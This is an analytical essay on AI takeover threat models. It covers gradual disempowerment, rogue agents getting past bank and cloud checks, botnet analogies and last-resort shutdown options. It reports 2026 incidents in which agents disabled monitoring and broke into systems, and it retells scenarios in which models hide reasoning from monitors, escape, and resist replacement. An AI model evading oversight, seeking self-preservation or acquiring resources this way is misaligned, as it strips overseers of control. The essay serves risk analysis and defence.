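Using influence in one area to make up for a loss in another can backfire. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters respond by voting to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People can still afford food and rent, but they now rely on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. If the government later cuts the payments or postpones an election, they can't threaten to stop working. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising to shift future laws and public opinion in their favour.

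Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have little control over what the economy produces or how their country is run. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The argument that people would lose bargaining power is convincing, since an employer or a government that doesn't need people has less reason to listen to them. The argument for the extreme outcome is weaker, because it also requires that people lose their savings, their property and the legal protection of both.

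### Measurable goals and companies that serve one another

Christiano (2019) described an earlier version of the idea in *What failure looks like*, arguing that AI would make people much better at reaching goals they can measure than goals they can't. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are. If it tells a very capable system to reduce the number of reports, the system may discourage victims from reporting crimes. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures, but Christiano expects that the systems would eventually become too complicated for people to correct, and that people would gradually lose control.

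The second part of Christiano's account ends "with a bang". Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Like the system in Bostrom's sandbox story, they would behave well as long as that helped them. Then, once people could no longer manage without automated systems, many of those systems might fail at once during a war or a major cyberattack. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

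*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web" of automated companies. Software first helps managers and then replaces them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated mining, construction and manufacturing companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until the group can operate without anyone outside it. Customers are delighted with the cheap goods, so competition authorities find no harm to consumers. By the time people realise that the companies aren't serving human interests, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down.

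Critch tells the story several times with different details. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate too. The ending stays the same because competition pushes every company in the same direction. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would not stop the process. The agent-run shops and businesses of 2026, most of which lost money, are very far from this scenario.

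The accounts differ on whether well-behaved AI would solve the problem. Christiano attributes his scenario to a failure to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, thinks people could lose control even if every system faithfully did what its owner asked. One reply is that a faithful and capable AI adviser would warn its owner where the competition was leading, and the owners could then agree on limits. But each owner would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

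How much competition disadvantages a cautious company depends on how much caution slows its growth. Suppose two companies grow by reinvesting their profits, but one spends 5 percent of its profits on human supervision. By the time its rival has grown a hundredfold, the cautious company has grown about 79-fold and is still a serious competitor. If waiting for human approval halves its growth rate, however, it has grown only tenfold. Critch's story is much more plausible in the second case. Occasionally checking samples of an AI system's work would probably be closer to the first case, and approving every decision would be closer to the second.

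Companies can also lose out to competitors by being reckless. Uber gave up developing self-driving cars after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after Cruise lost its California permit over an accident in 2023. Their more cautious rival Waymo survived. Competition works best as a check on recklessness when an accident is visible and people can tell who caused it. In the scenarios described by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, the harm instead builds up across many companies over many years.

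### When one failure is enough

People might also hand over so much to an AI system that a single fault could cause a disaster. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this a "state of vulnerability". In this state, the system has, or could get by itself, enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People can create this state by granting permissions one at a time, or the system can create it by acquiring access that nobody meant to give it.

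Either an alignment failure or an ordinary malfunction could then set off the disaster. Stix and colleagues give a harmless example of a malfunction from early GPT models. Because of a gap in its training, a model asked about the rare string "SolidGoldMagikarp" explained the word "distribute" instead. A similarly unexpected error could be much more serious in a system that controls a power grid. The agent that pays suppliers without checks creates a small state of vulnerability, since one bad payment could cost its company millions.

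Stix and colleagues distinguish a bounded loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, from a strict one, which ends in human extinction. They argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to one or the other, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. This is true in principle, but "eventually" could be a very long time. If the chance of a disastrous failure is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

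1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it is about 40 percent likely within 50 years. With a 0.1 percent chance, it is about 5 percent likely. Stix and colleagues do not estimate this yearly chance, and most malfunctions would be far too small to count as disasters. But they rightly point out that the risk changes whenever somebody updates the model or gives it a new permission, so a good record before the change may be weak evidence of safety afterward.

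They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires. If society reaches a state of vulnerability anyway, they recommend using tests, monitoring and emergency plans to keep a failure from becoming a disaster. They expect economic pressure to make the limits on permissions harder to maintain. Gradual disempowerment would prolong the state of vulnerability, because people who have come to depend on a system can't easily take its permissions away.

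### What people have handed over so far

Delegation has gone furthest in writing software. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). This figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do, since an engineer can describe a program, let Claude write it and reject the result. But supervision becomes harder as the amount of code grows. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and Claude writes 900, somebody has to review those 900 lines or trust another AI system to do it.

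An AI company is also an unusual employer. Its staff know the tools well and can often test within minutes whether a program works, while a hospital can't test a new treatment plan that quickly. But delegating work to AI matters more at an AI company than almost anywhere else, because the code may help build the next model, and some takeover scenarios begin inside AI companies.

The best-known example in government is Diella, an AI system that began as an assistant on the Albanian government's website. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders, the contracts that companies compete for. A year later, bringing AI into public procurement was still only a goal for the autumn of 2027, according to the Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

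In November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that Diella, the "AI minister", will collect each company's details from more than 40 public registers, so bidders won't have to gather the paperwork themselves. Diella will also help officials write specifications, calculate price limits and evaluate bids, but people will make the decisions.

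The plan could still shift real power. If officials accept nearly every evaluation that Diella produces, people will make the decisions only on paper. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pattern in lawmaking, where politicians might keep their votes but rely on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. Whoever builds such a system also gains influence. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, found that the agency behind Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*.

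### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how far delegation should go. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

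The argument for delegating decisions to AI is similar to the one for self-driving cars. If an AI system clearly makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, requiring a human to decide means more people die. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, although not all of them welcome it.

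Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and people should supervise its use in building new models. He also accused rival executives of talking about human control without changing what their companies build. Axios stood by its report. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

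In practice the two sides are closer than they sound, since they all sell agents that do more and more work unsupervised. Amodei's distinction is sensible for a single task but becomes less clear as tasks add up. Evaluating one bid for a road contract is a task, but a system that evaluates every bid in a country has a large say in how the government spends its money, even though nobody has asked it to govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, worries about a similar outcome, in which people formally remain in charge of finance and politics but no longer understand them.

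### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the best-known alternative to these scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology*. The two Princeton computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They present this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. According to an Aalborg University summary, they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and existing institutions to keep it under human control.

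They base the prediction on three stages in the spread of a technology. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, illustrates the stages with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Inventions can come quickly while diffusion is slow, because firms have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and work out who is liable for mistakes. Electricity is the usual example. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work.

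This argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new supporters, and suspected that these readers had misunderstood the thesis. Rapid progress since then is therefore not enough to refute the thesis. It would be harder to defend if diffusion also turned out to be fast.

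The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's code suggests that diffusion can be very fast when the users are experts and the work is digital. Albania had only begun building the system 14 months after appointing its minister, although the prime minister wanted it and no competitor stood in the way. The 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that the essay's argument is wrong. A more serious objection is that AI may be able to do much of the retraining and rewriting that now slows its own adoption, whereas electricity couldn't help factory owners redesign their buildings.

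Slow adoption would not rule out gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. The slower pace would give people more time to notice the problem and respond, so the disagreement is about whether they would use that time.

### Whether people could take control back

Some owners have already reversed course. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, it began recruiting people again because service quality had suffered. Voters and courts can also force a reversal, but more slowly. From 2016, an Australian government program known as Robodebt automatically sent welfare recipients demands for money, many of them wrong. The program used crude averages of people's income, not AI. The government abandoned this method in late 2019 after legal challenges and later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars.

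Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that in their account society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise, protest and change the course of events. People make choices both when they invent a technology and when they decide to use it.

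There are signs of such opposition. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Mills reports that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, argued that God had given dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents". But it is easier to oppose a data centre that is noisy and raises electricity bills than to give up a cheap and useful service.

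Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that those who profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence the response. Christiano adds that a country that slowed down alone would fall behind others economically and militarily. These are reasons why resistance might fail, but they don't prove that it would. Countries have agreed before, with varying success, to limit profitable or militarily useful technologies, including biological weapons and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

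Taking back control from an AI system also becomes harder over time. A city that replaces 40 planning officers with one can probably rehire most of them in the first year. After 15 years, many will have retired, universities may have closed their planning courses, and the city's records may be in a form that only the system can use easily. The city council could still legally switch the system off, but it would have no staff to process building permits.

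### Observations that would favour each side

Both sides expect companies to use more AI, so a rising share of AI-written code is weak evidence for either side. Kulveit and colleagues propose more informative measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. How people behave when a system fails or gives bad advice would also be useful evidence.

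| What to observe | Would favour gradual disempowerment | Would favour normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that testers deliberately plant in AI recommendations | Officials approve most of them | Officials catch most of them |
| Permissions after a serious failure | They return or grow within months | Owners or regulators keep them restricted until they fix the cause |
| A week without the AI system | The organisation can't do its essential work | Staff manage, though more slowly |
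| Adoption in hospitals, courts and ministries | It follows software within a few years | It takes decades |
| Laws that most voters want but AI companies oppose | They repeatedly fail | They pass, and authorities enforce them |

Wages are a less reliable signal than they might seem. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more productive at the remaining ones, but then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Good pay could therefore continue until quite late in the process, and people who waited for wages to fall before objecting might already have lost much of their bargaining power.

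## Detection, shutdown and other obstacles

When people widen an AI system's role, its owner keeps the legal right to switch it off, even if using that right becomes expensive. A rogue agent would have no such owner, but it would depend on banks, chip owners and model companies that have good reason to get rid of it. Some of them could stop an agent only while it was small, while others could still seriously damage a population of agents that had been running for months.

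### Identity checks

A bank must verify a new customer's identity. It typically asks for a name, an address and an official document, often compares the document with live video of the customer's face, and checks the name against sanctions lists. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious transfers. Cloud companies usually ask for less. Many accept an email address, a phone number and a payment card, so they rely mostly on the card issuer's identity check.

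These checks are a serious obstacle for an agent acting alone. All the models in AISI's 2025 tests failed them, although better image generators have probably made them easier to pass since. Smaller services are less demanding, and one agent in the British government test registered with six of them. An agent can also apply to many companies. If each application independently had a 1 percent chance of success, applying to 200 companies would give it an 87 percent chance of getting at least one account. The true figure would be lower, because companies share information about fraud and a document that fails at one bank will probably fail at the next.

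The larger weakness is that an identity check establishes who opened an account, not who uses it, so a person acting for an AI system can pass with a real passport. Monitoring the account afterwards is therefore more useful against an agent than the initial check. An account that receives hundreds of small payments and spends nearly all the money on computing power looks unusual, whoever opened it. But it also resembles a small software company's account, and a bank that froze every such account would lose many honest customers.

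### Chips and cloud companies

The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that run AI models, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive roughly 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud computing. Any of these three cloud providers can cut off a customer within minutes of deciding to.

This concentrated ownership is a stronger barrier to building a better model than to staying in operation, because it works much better against a few large users than against many small ones. If each copy used one chip, the full population of 14,600 copies in the growth calculation would occupy well under 1 percent of the AI chips that Nvidia sells in a year, scattered among ordinary customers. Cloud companies can see a customer's bills and network traffic, but they generally don't inspect what the customer's programs are doing, because businesses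 pay them to keep that private. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and the few companies that own so many could hardly overlook it.

Governments could make chips easier to trace by monitoring shipments and requiring features that report a chip's location. This would help them find smuggled or stolen chips, but it would do little about an agent renting a chip in an ordinary data centre, because the chip's location is already known.

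### Cutting off the model

A company that sells access to a model sees more of an agent's activity than a bank or a cloud company does, because it receives every request the agent sends to the model. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using Claude against about 30 organisations. It banned accounts as it identified them and took about ten days to work out the extent of the operation. By then the hackers had broken into a few of their targets.

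This obstacle exists only if the agent runs a closed model and can't interfere with monitoring. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An outside customer's agent would have less opportunity to do this, so a provider may find it easier to monitor its customers' agents than its own.

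### People who notice

Hugging Face caught the July intrusion without OpenAI's help, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. In the British test, the software maintainer refused malicious code without needing special equipment. But the first two organisations Anthropic reached about its agents' break-ins had not noticed them.

Small chances add up over many attempts, which helps an agent at the bank but here raises its risk of being reported. If an agent deals with 200 people and each has a 1 percent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is also 87 percent. An agent that needs many suppliers, customers and helpers is therefore much more exposed than one that needs a single front.

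A report still has to reach somebody who understands it. OpenAI's leaders, for example, didn't realize in time how much the message board seen in May mattered. Governments could have a similar problem on a larger scale. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior advisers to the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to identify the attacker before they could shape an international response. Mistakenly blaming another country might have started a conflict while the agents kept running.

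### Two botnets

People have been trying to remove unwanted programs from other people's computers for decades. The histories of two botnets (networks of hijacked computers that take instructions from their operators), Emotet and Conficker, give some idea of how such efforts go.

| | Emotet | Conficker |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | 2014 | November 2008 |
| Infected computers | About 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | An estimated 9 to 15 million in January 2009 |
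| Source of instructions | About a hundred servers | A list of web addresses that changed daily, and later other infected computers |
| Response | Police took over the servers in January 2021 | Companies blocked the addresses from early 2009 |
| Result | Operators lost the network within days, but began rebuilding it that November | Operators lost most of their control, but about 500,000 computers were still infected in 2019 |

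Emotet spread mainly through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukrainian police estimated it at $2.5 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

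Authorities from eight countries took part in the operation against Emotet, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with files that cut the infected computers off from the botnet. Schaffer explains that the police had to hit all the servers at once because the operators could otherwise have moved to backups. The preparations took more than two years, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (2021). Ukrainian police arrested two people, but other criminals remained free and could start again.

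Conficker spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a few weeks earlier, infecting computers whose owners hadn't installed the update. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a group to fight it. They worked out which addresses the worm would try each day and registered or blocked them first. When the worm's creators released a version that could choose from 50,000 addresses a day, the group had to coordinate with registries in more than 100 countries and territories. It largely succeeded, and the creators never made much use of the network they had built, but blocking addresses did not remove the worm from infected computers.

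Conficker infections fell from 9 million to 500,000 in ten years, which is about 25 percent a year, or 0.08 percent a day. The growth formula for rogue agents used a shutdown rate of 2 percent of copies a day, about 25 times as high. If owners removed AI agents as slowly as they removed Conficker, shutdowns would hardly slow a population's growth.

AI copies would probably not last as long as Conficker. Conficker used so little computing power that most owners had no reason to notice it, but an AI copy running on an expensive chip would slow down everything else on it, and the owner would soon investigate. Small models on neglected household devices are the closest match to Conficker in this respect.

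AI agents would be harder to deal with in other ways. A worm can't adapt by itself, so Conficker's creators had to write a new version whenever defenders blocked the old one, whereas an AI agent could look for another approach without help. Computers infected with Emotet waited for instructions from its operators, but copies of an AI agent could keep working towards their goal even after losing contact with one another. Taking over a few servers would therefore not be enough to stop them, and there might be no human operator to arrest.

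### AI systems working for the defenders

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner, who can then repair it. Defenders would usually have better models than a rogue agent. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that they would also have far more computing power. A rogue AI might have to gather it from scattered, defended devices, while defenders could openly use whole data centres.

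But finding a flaw doesn't protect a computer until somebody installs the repair, and the Conficker worm infected millions of computers after the repair was available. A defending system also can't lawfully enter someone else's computer to delete a rogue copy without permission from the owner or a court. Defenders have to trust their own AI as well. METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of an attack in which the model itself had taken part.

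Vermeer considers two more aggressive tools, both speculative. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing time that a rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. It would need enough independence to beat an adaptable opponent and enough restraint to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that no system could have both. More computing power might make up for the disadvantage of restraint, so he considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options in his study.

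*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues more broadly for protecting computers and infrastructure in advance. If those defences could withstand a hostile superintelligence, they would also withstand one controlled by a criminal, a hostile state or a company, and openly released models would be much less dangerous. The argument is attractive because defenders wouldn't need to know who was going to attack. But it doesn't cover an agent that earns money lawfully or persuades an employee to help, since neither requires breaking into anything.

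### Last-resort options

Vermeer's study considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. He looks for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global effect. The options he considers include using AI tools, shutting down the internet and exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics.

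The pulses might harm people more than the AI. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls reduces it about tenfold. Large computing facilities could therefore survive while the power grid failed, leaving people without electricity when they needed to respond. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer adds that nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without trying them.

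Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard to do. The internet has no central switch, and its traffic passes through more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Governments could cause severe disruption by cutting off the small number that carry a large share of the traffic, but Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time. Many of the companies that would have to cooperate are outside the United States. A shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services and traffic control from the first hour, and a capable AI might find other ways to communicate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove its copies without using the internet to organise the work.

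Vermeer concludes that none of the options is reliable, and that governments should plan a joint response before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. This seems right for the opponent he describes. But his conclusion gives little indication of how hard it would be to stop today's agents, because he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He notes that these would probably be better wherever authorities knew where the AI was running. Agents that rent their chips and can't maintain the hardware would be far more vulnerable to them than Vermeer's opponent.

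### What changed after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI made the most changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards that followed, including training its most advanced models without live internet access.

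In September the company also proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It covers every research job in which a model produces output. Output also stops if the system fails, which is sensible because an agent or accident that disabled the system would stop the models too. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to detect a problem. In July, the alert that prompted OpenAI to investigate came 11 days after the agents began using their message board, so a faster switch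 would have made little difference without earlier detection. The system also can't stop a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

In August Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more powerful models to safety projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the main reasons as better security for the weights and better alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely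 more than a few months apart. Giving up that much time makes the commitment more credible, but Anthropic can end the delay whenever it chooses.

Governments have begun to apply pressure that companies can't withdraw. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from what he considers risky practices, Boone reports. California used the same legal theory against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security.

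OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The incidents at Irregular support that claim about the industry, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate. A coalition of 15 states is also questioning the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes. In Congress, lawmakers were working in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

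Some legal duties already existed when the agents attacked. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its practices matched California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Like OpenAI's halt system, this deadline takes effect only after somebody discovers the problem. A duty to search test records regularly would address the 2026 failures more directly, since Anthropic found its three incidents only when it looked through old runs.

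### Early detection and established populations

The faster the agents multiply, the more damage a late discovery does. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three months. In that time, a population that doubled every 25 days, as in the growth calculation for rented chips, would grow about twelvefold. One that doubled every six days on hijacked machines would in theory grow more than 30,000-fold, but in practice it would run out of suitable machines first.

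| Obstacle | Against an agent that people discover early | Against a large, established population |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Can deny it a first account | Weak, since it already has accounts and perhaps human fronts |
| Chip and cloud owners | Can remove a known customer at once | Strong against copies that rent chips, weak against copies on hijacked devices |
| Model providers | Can close its account | Strong if the copies share a provider, useless if they run an open model |
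| Watchful people | Can stop a single attempt | Likely to notice something, but slow to remove every copy |
| The developer's halt system | Strong while the model runs only on the developer's hardware | Useless against copies elsewhere |
| Defending AI systems | Can find and repair the flaws it would use | Probably strong, if owners and courts let them act |

Early detection therefore matters most for the developer's halt system and for identity checks. Chip owners and model providers could still cripple a large population of copies, and this might become easier as the population grew, because thousands of similar customers leave a clearer pattern than one does. They would lose this power only if the copies stopped renting chips and models.

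But copies that didn't rely on rented chips and commercial models would be much less capable. A network of hijacked household devices might survive for years, much as Conficker did, but with very little computing power. For agents at this level, what makes a population hard to remove also keeps it slow and poor. A population could escape this trade-off if owners of good chips chose to shelter it, or if it became too useful for its customers to give up.

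## From outside influence to lasting control: the full scenarios

A group of AI agents that people find too useful to give up still controls very little, because its customers could change their minds or a government could seize the machines. A takeover requires power that people can't take back even if nearly all of them want to. Four scenarios cover the whole route from a developer's computers to that point. They differ in how much has to happen outside the company, and each depends especially on one step.

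### One superintelligence without rivals

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides a takeover into four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, at first with a lot of human help.
2. The AI becomes better at designing AI than the researchers are. Each improvement helps it make the next one, and its abilities rise very quickly.
3. It prepares in secret. It pretends to be cooperative, gets out of confinement if necessary, and gathers money, computing power and human helpers.
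4. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps beginning with a strike that removes all opposition.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would help such a system, including hacking, persuasion and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it far exceeds what the rest of the world can do together. An AI with the hacking superpower could therefore out-hack all the world's security experts combined, and would have little trouble getting past a bank's identity check.

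The scenario depends mostly on the second phase, because the AI gains these abilities there. Without it, the AI would enter the third phase with roughly the skills of today's agents, and would have to deal with landlords, banks and suspicious strangers as they do. Bostrom also assumes the AI has no equals yet. The leading American developers are now rarely more than a few months apart, so a system would have to go from ordinary to dominant within that time.

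### A model that hides until people need it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tell a more detailed story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary's study guide of the same title retells it. An invented company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve mathematical problems. Sable develops a new way of thinking that the company's safety monitors don't recognise. Galvanic will train it further on that night's work, so Sable shapes its reasoning to pass its plans on to later copies. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, but doesn't because the proof would attract attention.

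Galvanic then sells Sable to large companies. The copies on their networks begin to coordinate, steal Sable's weights and set up an unwatched copy on 2,000 chips. Sable can't yet make itself much smarter, because further training might change its goals, the same problem its makers had with it. Instead, it gathers money and helpers through a smaller public model that it has secretly replaced, and sabotages competing AI projects. Then it starts a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months. The survivors need Sable to design their treatments and robots to replace the workers who died. It takes Sable three years to understand itself well enough to become a superintelligence, and by then nobody can stop it.

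The scenario depends mostly on the months between Sable's release and the pandemic, when thousands of copies act together inside other people's networks and nobody realises what they are. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) finds this unrealistic. In the story, intelligence agencies blame Sable's attacks on human hackers, the early customers use it uncritically, and there is no meaningful regulation.

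Events have mostly supported him. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so real systems have come close to Sable's starting level, at least in mathematics. By the end of that month, developers had disclosed several break-ins by their own agents, OpenAI had twice paused training, and California had sued the company. But some of those break-ins had gone unnoticed for months, so it seems plausible that an AI could hide its actions for a few months, though much less plausible that it could do so for years across thousands of customers.

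Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objects that the book barely defends the "fast takeoff" its story relies on, a sharp jump in AI ability from below human level to far above it. AI in Context's video of the story makes Sable more like current models. Its Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, while the original reasons in strings of numbers and works as a single mind. The story then depends less on new inventions, but Sable is easier to catch because people and monitoring programs can read words.

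### Many weak agents and one strong one

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) is an alternative version of AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly capable models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. In this version, rogue agents begin to spread in mid-2026, after someone openly releases a model that can copy itself across rented computers.

| Date | Rogue AIs | What happens |
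|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | About 100,000 | 70 percent exist to make money, 20 percent wage cyberwar for states, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent are destructive |
| Early 2027 | About 1 million | China steals Agent-2, both superpowers use it for cyberattacks, and it leaks to everyone else |
| Mid-2027 | 1.7 million | Terrorists use it to work on a biological weapon, and governments hurriedly set up monitoring |
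| August 2027 | Not given | A pandemic of uncertain origin begins |
| October 2027 | Not given | Agent-4 learns that a safer model will replace it, and escapes |
| Late 2027 to early 2028 | Not given | The United States and China build a superintelligence together, and Agent-4's successor accepts territory in space |

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, more than a million rogue agents cause a lot of crime and fear but never come close to taking over. They lack the computing power to improve themselves much, and in a reply below the scenario, someone who appears to be the author says that models like Agent-2 are too large for the population to exceed a few million. The scenario turns into a struggle for control only when Agent-4, the leading company's best model, escapes. That struggle therefore depends mostly on Agent-4's escape, and the spread of weaker agents mainly affects how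 well prepared people are for it.

This is the only one of the four scenarios that ends in a compromise. Both sides could destroy each other, so they divide up the solar system. People keep the Earth, which makes the ending fairly hopeful, but they can never take back what the rogue AI has gained.

### A takeover that begins inside the company

In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Platformer reports. The figure is her judgment of how far the attack had moved from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier towards a takeover, not the probability that a takeover will happen.

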